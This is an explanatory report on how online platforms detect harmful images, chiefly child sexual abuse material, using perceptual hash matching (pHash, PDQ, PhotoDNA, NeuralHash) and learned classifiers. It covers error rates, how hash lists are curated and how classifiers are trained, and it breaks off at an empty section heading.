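# Perceptual Hash Matching and Learned Classifiers for Detecting Harmful Images

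## Two ways to find a harmful image

Online platforms use two kinds of software to find harmful images that users upload. Perceptual hash matching reduces each image to a short numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that people have already judged harmful. A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely an image is to belong to a harmful category. Hash matching has the longer history. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College built to find images of child sexual abuse, dates from 2009, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator.

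Suppose a parent posts a photograph of the family at the beach. The platform's server computes the photograph's fingerprint and searches a list for anything close to it. The photograph isn't on the list, so the search finds no match. The server then runs the classifier, which gives the photograph a score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform sends only images scoring above 0.9 to a human reviewer, so the photograph goes up without human review.

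If an upload's fingerprint matches one on the list, the platform knows that the upload looks almost the same as a particular image that somebody once examined. When there is no match but the classifier gives a score of 0.97, the platform has a guess, perhaps a very good one, about what the picture shows, even though no reviewer may ever have seen it.

### Known and new material

Known material consists of images that people have reviewed, judged harmful and added to a hash list, which is a shared database of fingerprints. An image that hotline analysts reviewed and listed in 2019 is known if someone uploads it again today. New material, which many sources call "novel", consists of harmful images that are on no list, whatever their age. It includes a photograph taken this morning and one that a small group has shared privately for ten years. An AI-generated image also starts out as new, but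 it becomes known once it is reviewed and listed. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, mentions a list of AI-generated abuse images that platforms can obtain.

Hash matching finds only known material, as the Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, says in *Understanding CSAM detection*, its summary of an April 2026 webinar with staff from Microsoft, Google and Snap. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material, meaning images or videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children.) Classifiers are meant to find the material that hash matching misses. In its *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that receives platforms' reports of CSAM, calls them "uniquely capable" of detecting newly produced or little-circulated images. "Uniquely" here means among automated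 tools, since users and moderators also find and report new material.

NCMEC cites an estimate by Google that about 90% of the imagery Google reports is already known. This doesn't measure the share of all circulating CSAM that is on a list, because a company that searches with lists will mostly find listed images. There is better evidence that the same images recur. Platforms sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which only 13.9 million were distinct, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions.

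### Fingerprints and scores

A fingerprint can be a cryptographic hash or a perceptual hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a file changes at all, even by one pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly, such as when it is shrunk. To compare two perceptual hashes, the platform measures the distance between them, often by counting the bits in which they differ. It also sets a match threshold, the distance at or below which two hashes count as the same image. With a threshold of 10 bits, for example, hashes that differ in 10 or fewer bits match.

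A perceptual hash summarises how a whole picture looks and contains no information about what the objects in it are. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. When two different images have matching hashes, by accident or by design, this is called a collision.

A cryptographic hash match comes very close to establishing that an image shows abuse, provided the list is sound, but a perceptual hash match means only that two fingerprints lie within the threshold. Public explanations sometimes blur this difference. Dan Sexton, the technology chief of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK hotline, argues in *Separating fact from fiction* (2026) that hash matching amounts to checking whether "this number" is in the database, and that a hit establishes that the image shows abuse. However,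 he also calls for robust ways to correct false positives, which would hardly be necessary if every hit were certain.

A classifier can examine an upload without a list of known images. Its developers train it beforehand on many labelled images, and it can then score any picture, including a new one. Google's Content Safety API, for example, sorts images by how urgently a person should review them, and a higher priority means that CSAM is more likely. Each platform has to decide which scores lead to a block, to human review or to no action.

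Hash matching can use AI, as classifiers do. NeuralHash, which Apple developed and then abandoned after criticism, uses a neural network to compute its fingerprints. It still counts as hash matching because its output is useless without a list to compare it with.

### Counting mistakes

Three measures appear often in the evidence on both methods, and a made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 100 of them are harmful. A detector flags 120 images, 90 of which are harmful.

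- Recall is the share of harmful images that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that are in fact harmful: 90 of 120, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the detector flags: 30 of 9,900, or about 0.3%.

The 75% and the 0.3% describe the same thirty mistakes. It matters which figure a company publishes, because 75% sounds poor and 0.3% sounds excellent.

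Precision also depends on the proportion of images that are harmful. If the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, scans 10,000 uploads of which only 10 are harmful, it flags 9 harmful images and about 30 harmless ones, so its precision drops to roughly 23%. Precision measured on a test set with a high proportion of harmful images is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform's own uploads.

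Recall depends on which images are counted. A matcher that catches every copy of every listed image has perfect recall on known material and zero recall on new material. Comparing its recall with a classifier's makes sense only when both are measured on the same pool of images.

### The harms and the lists

These tools are mostly used against CSAM, intimate image abuse, and terrorist content. Intimate image abuse means sharing, or threatening to share, a person's intimate images, real or faked, without their consent. Terrorist content includes propaganda and footage that attackers record of their own violence.

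Most of the public evidence concerns CSAM, partly because the tools for detecting it are the oldest. US law also requires companies to report CSAM when they become aware of it, which provides data to study. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. There is also unusually wide agreement about what the category contains, at least at its core. The IWF's *All-time hash data* describes a baseline standard from Interpol, and material that meets it is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries.

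The other two harms are harder to define by what an image shows. Consent is not visible in a photograph, so the same one can be shared willingly in one message and abusively in another. Ofcom points out that terrorism has no single agreed definition. Legal definitions tend to depend on the purpose behind an act, and the same video clip may be propaganda on one account and news on another. Fingerprints can still match such material, but it is harder to say what the correct classifier score would be.

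Four bodies that keep hash lists matter most here, and they differ in who looks at the images.

NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list for technology companies. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 online service providers.

At the IWF, a human assessor views every item and grades its severity, and a separate team checks the assessments. The IWF's hash list contained 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 of its member organisations subscribed to the list that year.

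StopNCII is a hash-matching service for adults' own intimate images, run by the British charity SWGfL and developed with Meta. The person depicted computes the hash on their own device, and the picture never leaves the device. If a matching upload appears, the platform reviews it, according to StopNCII's *FAQ*. By November 2025 the service was protecting 2 million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18.

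For terrorist content, technology companies share hashes through a database kept by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body to which they belong. Each member decides what to do about a match. In its annual report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) counted about 2.3 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items. Seven more platforms, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic, joined during 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

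The meaning of a match depends on the list. Analysts have checked each image on NCMEC's list three times, whereas StopNCII knows only that one person has described the image as their own, and no one independent looks at it until after a match. The sizes of the lists aren't comparable either, because the number of hashes can be several times the number of pictures, as GIFCT's ratio of hashes to items shows.

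### Who can test a detector

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, so university researchers can't collect a test set of it as they could with images of cats or traffic signs, and a small company can't test a detector on real examples before buying it.

This affects the two methods unequally. A perceptual hash function processes all images the same way, whatever they depict, so researchers can use harmless pictures to study many of its properties, such as how well hashes survive everyday changes to a photograph and how often unrelated photographs collide. Ofcom reproduces one such accidental collision, for NeuralHash, from a public collection of ordinary photographs. Researchers with access to a CSAM classifier can use harmless pictures to measure its false positive rate, but measuring its recall requires real abuse images and someone with lawful access to them.

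Few such measurements are public. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) complain that platforms have had fewer than a handful of classifiers for new CSAM to choose from, all of them opaque. A model card describes how developers built a model and how well it performs. OpenAI (2026) published one with its own CSAM image classifier on 16 November 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues call it the first in the field. OpenAI could produce it because a partnership with NCMEC let the company train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases. The figures are valuable, but they come from the classifier's maker, and rival developers publish no model cards, so nobody can yet tell whether their classifiers perform better.

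Organisations must also apply for access to the finished classifier, and approval depends on whether they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, a free review tool that works with the classifier.

Hash lists are difficult to inspect. When the underlying files are illegal to hold, an outsider may be unable to check whether any entry was wrongly included, by mistake or on purpose. GIFCT lets its members dispute a label or a listing, but only member companies can access the database.

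NCMEC notes that companies do not usually disclose how many images they detected with hashes and how many with classifiers. Outside comparisons of the two methods therefore rely on partial figures, often from parties that have built or sold one of the tools.

### What a comparison has to settle

To choose between the methods or decide how far to trust each, a platform needs to know how often each is wrong and in which direction, since missing an abuse image and falsely accusing someone are very different failures. Average error rates aren't enough, because some uploaders try to defeat the detector. They may alter a harmful image until the detector misses it (evasion), or make a harmless image whose fingerprint matches a listed one, so that an innocent person comes under suspicion. How much an attacker must know about the detector to do either is a separate question.

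Image generators raise the question of whether lists of known images can keep up when new material costs almost nothing to make, and whether a classifier trained on photographs still works on generated images. Another question is what each check exposes about the many users who have uploaded nothing wrong, and whether that changes if the check runs on their own phone before encryption or upload (client-side scanning). Courts and police have to decide what a match or a classifier score justifies, given that a person may have examined the original of a matched image, while nobody has examined an image that has only been scored. A platform that uses both methods has to decide which to run first, what to do when they disagree, and when a person looks at the image.

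## How a perceptual hash match is made

The keeper of a hash list computes a hash, or fingerprint, of an image that reviewers have judged harmful. Often years later, a platform runs the same function on each upload. Hany Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* divides most such systems into preprocessing, extraction and comparison. In more detail, the platform normalises the image, reduces it to coarse features, turns the features into bits, measures the distance between the resulting hash and the listed ones, applies a match threshold and acts on the result.

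### Keeping what survives copying

A 12-megapixel colour photograph consists of 36 million numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Sending it through a messaging app can change most of these numbers without visibly changing the picture, so a useful perceptual hash has to be based on properties of the image that such processing barely affects.

Farid builds up to such a fingerprint from simpler versions that have flaws. The simplest is the picture's average colour. In red, green and blue, this is (92, 88, 73) for a photograph of a welder and (155, 153, 17) for a sunflower, so the two are easy to tell apart, and recompressing the welder photograph might shift a value by only one step. But only about 16.8 million such triples exist, so unrelated pictures are bound to share one. Cutting the picture into a 6 by 6 grid and averaging each block gives 108 numbers, which allow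 more than enough combinations. But two landscapes with blue sky over green hills still get nearly the same numbers, and a slight colour shift across the whole picture changes every number. Farid's next version records how sharply brightness changes inside each block. Those changes mark the edges of objects, which stay in place when somebody adjusts the colours.

Perceptual hash functions used in practice usually begin by converting the image to grey and shrinking it to a small fixed size. After this step, a large colour image and a small grey copy of it are almost identical, and the rest of the computation is quick.

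### A worked example: pHash

Ofcom describes pHash as probably the best-known perceptual hash without a commercial background. The usual reference for pHash is Zauner's diploma thesis, *Implementation and Benchmarking of Perceptual Image Hash Functions* (2010).

The function converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves 1,024 brightness values. Some versions blur the picture slightly first. A face loses its detail at this size, but the layout of light and dark remains.

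Next comes a discrete cosine transform, or DCT. It rewrites the 1,024 brightness values as 1,024 weights, one for each of a fixed set of striped and chequered patterns. Any grey picture is a sum of these patterns in the right proportions, and each weight is the amount of one pattern. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the weight is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{31}\sum_{y=0}^{31} f(x,y)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{64}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{64}$$

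where $f(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$, and $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of half-waves that the pattern makes across and down. With $u=1$ and $v=0$ the pattern fades once from light on the left to dark on the right, so $F(1,0)$ is large when the left side of the picture is brighter. High values of $u$ and $v$ mean fine stripes, whose weights depend on texture, sharp outlines and noise. $F(0,0)$ is simply the total brightness.

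A row of four pixels with brightnesses 50, 60, 180 and 190 shows why this helps. The one-dimensional version of the formula gives the weights 480, −175, 0 and 57. If every pixel gets 10 units brighter, only the first weight, which is the total brightness, changes, from 480 to 520. Adding 4 to the first and third pixels and subtracting 4 from the other two, roughly as noise might, changes the weight of the slowest wave from −175 to −171, or about 2.5%, and the weight of the fastest wave from 57 to 68, or nearly a fifth.

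So pHash keeps the slow patterns by taking an 8 by 8 block of weights from the low-frequency corner of the 32 by 32 table and discarding the other 960. The version Ofcom describes also skips the lowest-frequency row and column, which include the total brightness.

Finally, the function finds the median of the 64 weights and writes a 1 for each weight above it and a 0 for each one below. These bits, in a fixed order, form the 64-bit fingerprint, which software usually writes as 16 hexadecimal characters. Each bit depends only on which side of the median its weight falls, so a light edit tends to flip only the few bits whose weights were already close to the median.

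Published versions of pHash differ in small ways. The documentation for DataEval, a software library, and Rust Digger's *Perceptual Hash*, which documents a Rust package, both specify a comparison with the median weight, whereas Ofcom describes a comparison with the average weight. Two pHash programs can therefore give different fingerprints for the same picture. A platform has to use exactly the same function as the list-keeper for the distances between their fingerprints to be meaningful.

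### Distance and the match threshold

The number of bits in which two fingerprints differ is called their Hamming distance. Take two short ones:

1011 0010
1001 0110

They differ at the third and sixth positions, so the distance is 2. Perham (2010), who wanted to keep near-identical pictures out of a website's galleries, gives a smaller example in *Detecting Duplicate Images with Phashion*. There, 1000 is closer to 0000, which is one bit away, than to 0011, which is three bits away. This count treats every bit alike. McKeown (2025) found that it can be improved, because the positions of the differing bits also carry information about how similar two pictures are.

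Two images count as a match if the distance between their hashes is below a chosen threshold. Farid illustrates the choice with ten versions of the welder photograph, starting with the original and growing more distorted, and two unrelated pictures. On the edge-based hash, the ten versions are between 0 and 0.52 from the original, and the unrelated pictures are at 0.60 and 0.63. A threshold of 0.2 would match the original and the two least distorted copies but miss the other seven. A threshold of 0.55 would match all ten versions and neither unrelated picture, but the margin is small, and among millions of unrelated pictures some would almost certainly fall below 0.55.

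Raising the distance threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless images. McKeown and Buchanan (2023) measured the distances between unrelated images and between originals and altered copies, using a million images and several functions, including pHash, PDQ and NeuralHash. Where the two sets of distances overlap, no threshold can separate them, so the platform has to choose which kind of error to accept. According to Farid, a service that wants to keep out legal adult pornography can tolerate missing altered copies more than one searching for CSAM can.

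Chance matches also become more common as the list grows. If every 64-bit fingerprint with 32 ones and 32 zeros were equally likely, an unrelated picture would fall within 10 bits of any given listed fingerprint about once in 44 million tries. Against a list of a million fingerprints, roughly one harmless upload in 44 would match something. With a threshold of 8 bits, the figure drops to about one in 1,400. The true rates would probably be higher, because many real pictures share similar layouts, such as sky above hills. Longer fingerprints make chance matches much rarer. If 40 of 256 bits may differ, the same proportion as 10 of 64, the chance of matching any given listed fingerprint is less than one in 10^28 under the same idealised assumption.

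Large platforms need very low false positive rates. Farid considers even a rate of 1 in 10,000 untenable for a service with billions of daily uploads. At that rate, one billion harmless uploads a day would produce 100,000 wrong matches.

Perceptual hash matching copes well with the small changes that images commonly undergo as people share them. Ofcom lists format conversion, slight loss of size or quality, and small added logos among the changes that perceptual hashes handle best. Matching becomes less reliable as edits get larger. De Geest, De Smet and colleagues, of Ghent University and Belgium's forensic institute, report that traditional perceptual hashes fall short on some common changes and on images doctored to avoid detection.

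### Searching the list and acting on a hit

The simplest search compares an upload's hash with every hash on the list, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the list. Farid suggests storing the list as a tree, so that each comparison rules out about half of the remaining hashes and doubling the list adds only one comparison. For the 12.1 million hashes that NCMEC was sharing at the end of 2025, that would mean about 24 comparisons instead of 12 million. This is the best case, because a search for near matches often has to follow more than one branch.

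When the software finds a fingerprint within the threshold, the platform can block the upload, hold it for a reviewer, report it, or apply another policy. How much of this a company automates depends on how far it trusts a resemblance between fingerprints. Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that fingerprints of this kind can't validate where a picture came from with high confidence, but remain valuable for manual forensic work. Finding copies is easier than proving origin, so their conclusion applies only partly here, though it supports having a person look at the image when a match has serious consequences.

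### The systems in use

Microsoft first deployed PhotoDNA, which Farid helped to develop while at Dartmouth College, on its Bing search engine and its cloud storage service. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, although a leaked software library implementing it surfaced in 2021. Companies and police forces need a licence to use it. In outline, according to Ofcom, it divides the image into squares and records the approximate strength of the edges in each, much as Farid's third version does. The resulting hash is long, at 1,152 bits, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024). Farid notes that similar images get similar but not necessarily identical PhotoDNA hashes, so the system needs a threshold for deciding when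 two hashes match.

Meta, then called Facebook, released PDQ as open-source software in August 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, say that it draws heavily on pHash, although the company built it from scratch. Like pHash, PDQ applies a DCT and sets each bit by comparing a weight with the median, but it keeps a 16 by 16 block of weights, which gives 256 bits. It also computes a quality score. An image with few features, such as a photograph of a blank wall, gets a low score, which means its fingerprint should not be relied on because it could resemble those of many other plain images.

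Because the code is public, any organisation can compute and exchange PDQ hashes, which Davis and Rosen give as one of their reasons for publishing it. StopNCII, for example, adopted PDQ for images. Farid argues that making a hash function public lets more researchers examine and improve it, but also lets people study how to evade it.

Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan to check photographs on users' devices. It uses a neural network to convert a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content. Each embedding can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A set of flat planes divides this space, and each plane produces one bit, 1 or 0 depending on which side the point falls, so 96 planes give 96 bits. This technique, called locality-sensitive hashing, works because points that are close together usually fall on the same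 side of a plane. If the planes are random, the chance that one of them separates two embeddings is the angle between the embeddings divided by 180 degrees. Two embeddings 9 degrees apart would therefore differ in about 5 of the 96 bits.

Apple's NeuralHash effectively sets the match threshold at zero. An altered copy matches only if it produces exactly the same 96 bits as the original, so all tolerance for alterations has to come from the neural network that computes the hash. Farid contrasts PhotoDNA, which gives similar images similar hashes, with NeuralHash, which gives each image a single numeric value. A single value suits a cryptographic procedure that compares lists without revealing them, because the procedure tests whether two values are equal.

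Copy-detection embeddings leave out the final step and compare the network's numbers directly. A widely used example is SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), which represents an image by 512 numbers. To train such a network, developers make altered copies of ordinary images and teach it to place each copy near its original and away from other images, so nobody has to label what the images show. Software then compares two images by their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

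Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used pHash and then SSCD to remove duplicates from a collection of images for training an image generator. After removing images with matching web addresses or pHashes, they removed another 5.22 million by searching for pairs whose SSCD similarity exceeded 0.75. They judged pHash unreliable for more heavily edited copies because the distances for those copies overlapped with the distances between unrelated pictures. According to SSCD's developers, a threshold of 0.75 gives 90% precision on a standard test set. One wrong match in ten may be tolerable when the only consequence is a slightly smaller training set, but it would be too many when matches are used to accuse people of a crime. A platform using SSCD for that purpose would need a stricter threshold and would catch fewer edited copies.

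Aubin and colleagues also looked at pairs just below the threshold. These were related but visually distinct images, such as different frames from one series, and SSCD correctly treated them as different. The same behaviour limits how well matching can detect abuse images. If an offender takes twenty photographs and analysts have listed only one, a copy detector working as intended will not find the other nineteen.

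SSCD, like NeuralHash, uses a trained network, but it is still a form of hash matching. It produces 512 numbers for an upload, and a platform can't tell from them whether the image is harmful until it compares them with the numbers for an image that somebody has already judged. Whether a match indicates harm depends on that judgement.

### How an image gets onto a list

Researchers have rarely studied how those judgements come about. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations and ran an experiment with reviewers from the Dutch National Police. Five of the seven organisations keep hash databases, which the study describes without naming their owners. (NCMEC did not respond to the invitation to take part.)

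Many people in the field regard triple verification, in which three trained reviewers must agree, as the gold standard. Only two of the five organisations require it for every image. At one, software takes batches of up to 2 million files and removes those already in the database. Reviewers then sort the rest without seeing one another's votes, and an image enters the permanent database after three identical votes. The other lists only severe abuse of real children under 13 and has fewer than 500,000 entries.

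The remaining three are less strict about review. One reviews each image anywhere from once to more than three times, depending on the content, and always reviews ambiguous pictures of older teenagers several times. Another, whose database exceeds 10 million entries, switched from three reviewers to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little. The fifth prescribes no review procedure. Its member organisations add hashes directly, following shared definitions, and any member can ask for a second look at an entry it thinks is wrong.

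Fewer reviews mean that staff see fewer terrible images, a strain that everyone Rottier and colleagues interviewed mentioned. The volume of images is another reason to reduce reviews. One police reviewer said, "I reviewed 120,000 images yesterday", which is about four a second over an eight-hour day.

To test how often experts agree, the experiment had two police reviewers sort 2,031 images and videos, which a colleague had already classified, into CSAM, animal pornography and other. When they couldn't see earlier votes, they agreed on 89.4% of files. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. When they could see earlier votes, agreement rose to 97.1% and kappa to 0.89. Part of that rise may come from earlier votes helping with hard cases, and part from reviewers following those votes, as Rottier and colleagues warn. So if a list's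 reviewers can see each other's votes, three approvals for an image may amount to much less than three independent opinions.

Adding a third reviewer revealed disagreement on about 8% of files, even though reviewers could see earlier votes. Rottier and colleagues discuss this figure as a false positive rate, but a split vote shows only that a case was unclear or that someone made a mistake, not who was right. Under a rule of three identical votes, a disputed image also stays off the list until more reviewers have seen it. The reviewers said they chose "other" when in doubt, which keeps illegal images off the list more often than it puts legal ones on.

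Reviewers found age hard to judge, especially in poor-quality files, and they disagreed over whether a pose or camera angle made a picture sexual. The most frequent cause of disagreement was what the police call series recognition. Under Dutch case law, every picture in a related set can count as CSAM if at least one shows explicit abuse. "On its own, this image is not punishable," one reviewer said of such a picture, before explaining that it belonged to a known series. If a list includes such pictures, an accurate match can bring up an image that looks harmless to a platform's moderator, who may wrongly conclude that the matching software has failed.

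Rottier and colleagues recommend keeping three independent reviews for material that may serve as evidence in criminal cases, but accepting two for hashes that platforms use to remove content, with a third reviewer when someone flags doubt. This would greatly reduce staff exposure to the images, but the two uses overlap. A US company that finds CSAM through a match has to report it to NCMEC, and the report may start a police investigation. The person who adds a hash can't know whether a future match will lead to a deleted file or an arrest. Two reviews are much easier to defend where an officer or moderator reliably checks the picture again before anything serious happens to the uploader.

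### What a wrong entry does

An error in a hash list carries over to every service that uses the list. For example, a tired reviewer might click on the wrong thumbnail and list an innocent family photograph of a beach. Interviewees told Rottier and colleagues that such slips happen, and that repeat review is partly meant to catch them. A perceptual hash extends the error beyond exact copies of the file to resized copies and to any other picture whose hash falls within the matching threshold. Providers often remove matches without checking them again, so one wrong entry can lead to removals on many platforms.

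An entry can also cause false matches when reviewers have made no mistake. Video matching often works by hashing individual frames, and many videos begin with a black screen or a standard title card. Farid warns list-keepers to remove these frames before hashing. If one black frame from a terrorist video gets onto a list, every film that fades to black will contain a match.

Errors in a hash list take longer to correct than to make. Someone has to notice the error, which is difficult when the law forbids most people to look at the original image, and the correction then has to reach every platform that holds a copy of the list. Old errors can also remain after the people who could explain them have left. Ofcom notes that there is no known way to convert a database from one hash function to another, so a list-keeper who wants to replace an outdated function has to recompute every hash from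 the original images. A keeper who no longer has those images must either abandon the entries or keep relying on judgements that no one can re-examine.

More services are likely to rely on these lists. Ofcom found that cost and membership conditions can keep some companies from using the databases, but list-keepers have begun to build tools for smaller firms. The IWF's *Image Intercept*, for example, uses hash matching to help small businesses detect known child sexual abuse images on their platforms. These businesses are unlikely to have specialists who can recognise a bad entry, so they depend almost entirely on the care of the reviewers who built the list.

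## How a learned classifier scores an image

Like a hash list, a classifier depends on people's judgements of earlier images. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores agree with reviewers' labels as closely as possible. The finished model computes a score for any upload from the upload's pixels and the weights, without looking up the earlier images.

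The best-documented CSAM classifier is the one OpenAI released with a model card in November 2026. It estimates how likely an image is to show abuse and separately assesses whether the image may be AI-generated, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the release. The classifier is for still images, and ROOST notes that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

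### Choosing and labelling the examples

Developers first decide which categories the model should tell apart. For instance, companies that report CSAM to NCMEC can mark each file with one of four codes, based on whether the child appears to have reached puberty and whether the image shows a sexual act or a sexualised display. A developer could train a model to predict all four codes or merge them into a single category. Merging gives the model more examples of each label, but a single score then doesn't indicate severity. OpenAI's classifier has a main detection signal, and its model card describes additional internal signals for severe subcategories.

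The harmless training examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If a developer trained a model on abuse images and an equal number of landscapes, street scenes and pet pictures, the model could score almost perfectly on that collection just by detecting bare skin. On a real platform, it would then flag adult pornography, swimwear advertisements and many family summer photos. To prevent this, the developer has to include many lawful pictures that resemble the harmful ones in some respect, such as adult pornography, medical photographs and children at the beach.

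Labels also contain mistakes, as the disagreements among the Dutch police reviewers suggest. Random mistakes do limited damage because they largely cancel out over many images, but consistent ones do more. If reviewers usually choose "other" when they are unsure whether a teenager is under 18, a model trained on their labels will give low scores to pictures of older teenagers.

Reviewers label some pictures as CSAM only because they belong to a known series. A hash list can include such a picture, but a classifier learns only from the pixels, which may show a clothed child on a sofa. Training on many of these pictures would raise the scores of ordinary photographs of children, so a developer may do better to leave the series pictures out of the training set, even where the law counts them as abuse material.

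Duplicates also need attention because the same abuse images recur so often. Suppose a developer randomly sets aside one file in ten as a test set, and the collection contains two copies of a picture. If one copy lands in the test set, the other has a 90% chance of being in the training set. The model would then do well on the test partly because it had memorised the pictures, and the result would overstate its ability to find new material. OpenAI's model card covers deduplication separately in its account of the data.

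Even with copies removed, the training and test sets may contain different photographs from the same series. These may show the same child, room and lighting, so a model trained on one has an advantage with another. A stricter test keeps all the images from one investigation together, in either the training set or the test set.

### Getting lawful access to the images

Developers of CSAM classifiers can't quickly collect a million training examples, as developers of spam filters can. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the US ban on possessing or creating CSAM makes it illegal even to test AI models with simulated material. By the same reasoning, a developer with too few training examples of some kind can't generate artificial ones, as developers of other image models routinely do.

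A developer who wants to train on real abuse images needs to work with a partner that can legally hold them, as OpenAI did with NCMEC. OpenAI has also supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would protect responsible work on detecting AI-generated abuse images. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states for a "safe harbor" that would shield good-faith prevention work.

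A developer that relies on a partner's image collection inherits any imbalances in it. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that classifiers trained on other data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, would perform quite differently from OpenAI's. OpenAI's classifier detects a smaller share of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children than of those tagged as showing children in other groups. The make-up of the training data is one possible cause, but Rodriguez and colleagues leave that for OpenAI to investigate. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure appearance, which is the only information about people that an image model can use.

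### Training on lawful substitutes

Most university researchers have no such partner, and many train models on related tasks for which lawful data exist. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues call these proxy tasks in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (2025). The usual pair is nudity detection, which a model can learn from adult pornography and everyday photographs, and age estimation, which it can learn from ordinary portraits of people whose ages are known. A program then combines the two scores, most simply by multiplying them. If the nudity model gives an image 0.9 and the age model gives it 0.8 for the presence of a child, the combined score is 0.72.

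The advantage of this method is that developers can train the whole system without possessing any illegal files, but neither model is trained on examples of abuse. Suppose the family beach photograph also had a topless sunbather in the background. The nudity model might give it 0.9 and the age model 0.95, for a combined score of about 0.86, although nothing in the picture is sexual and the sunbather is a stranger to the child. Developers can reduce this problem by applying both models to each person separately, but a toddler in a paddling pool would still get a high score.

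Misses also add up. If each of the two models finds 90% of what it is meant to find, and their failures are unrelated, the pair finds about 81%. In practice the failures are probably related, because a dark, blurred photograph is difficult for both models. An age estimator trained on posed portraits may also do badly on very different pictures.

Coelho and colleagues therefore recommend choosing proxy tasks deliberately and in regular consultation with police, who know what the real images look like. They applied this advice to recognizing indoor scenes, such as telling a bedroom from a kitchen, which can help investigators sort seized images. Their final model was not trained on any abuse images, but it showed promising results on a real collection of them. Someone with lawful access still had to supply that collection for the test.

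### From pixels to a score

In a typical modern classifier, a large neural network turns the image into an embedding, and a much smaller final stage turns the embedding into a score. Developers usually start with a large network that has already learned from millions of ordinary images to represent shapes, objects and scenes.

A common design, the vision transformer, shrinks the image to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and cuts it into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each square is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer of the network then updates the list for every square using the lists for all the others. In a beach photo, by the last layer, the list for a square of sand also reflects the sea behind it and the bucket beside it. The network then condenses these lists into a single list for the whole image, the embedding.

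A copy-detection network such as SSCD also produces an embedding, but it has to separate two different photographs from the same series. A classifier should put both on the same side of its decision boundary, because they show the same kind of thing. If analysts have listed only one photograph from a set of twenty, a good classifier could therefore flag the other nineteen.

The final stage can be very simple. If the embedding is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

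$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of $z=0$ gives a score of 0.5, large positive totals give scores near 1, and large negative totals give scores near 0.

Suppose a classifier for violent images uses embeddings of three numbers. Its weights are 2, 1 and −1, and its constant is −0.5. A still from a boxing match has the embedding (0.8, −0.2, 0.5). The total is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the score is about 0.60.

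During training, the computer compares this score with the label. If reviewers labelled the still as violent, the correct score is 1, and the usual measure of error, called the loss, is $-\ln s$, here 0.51. A score of 0.01 for the same image would give a loss of 4.6, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a less confident one. For an image labelled harmless, the loss is $-\ln(1-s)$.

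The computer then changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. For this kind of model, the change is the step size times the difference between label and score, times the matching number in the embedding. The difference here is 0.40, so with a step size of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic easy, the weights become about 2.32, 0.92 and −0.80, and the constant becomes −0.10. The same still now scores 0.76. Training repeats this over the whole collection, usually several times, with small steps so that no single image has too much influence.

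Developers can also let the corrections continue back into the large network, so that the embeddings suit the task better. This often improves accuracy, but the training computer needs the images throughout training. If the large network stays fixed, someone with lawful access to the images can compute the embeddings once, and the developer can train the final stage from the embeddings alone.

### Designs that other developers describe

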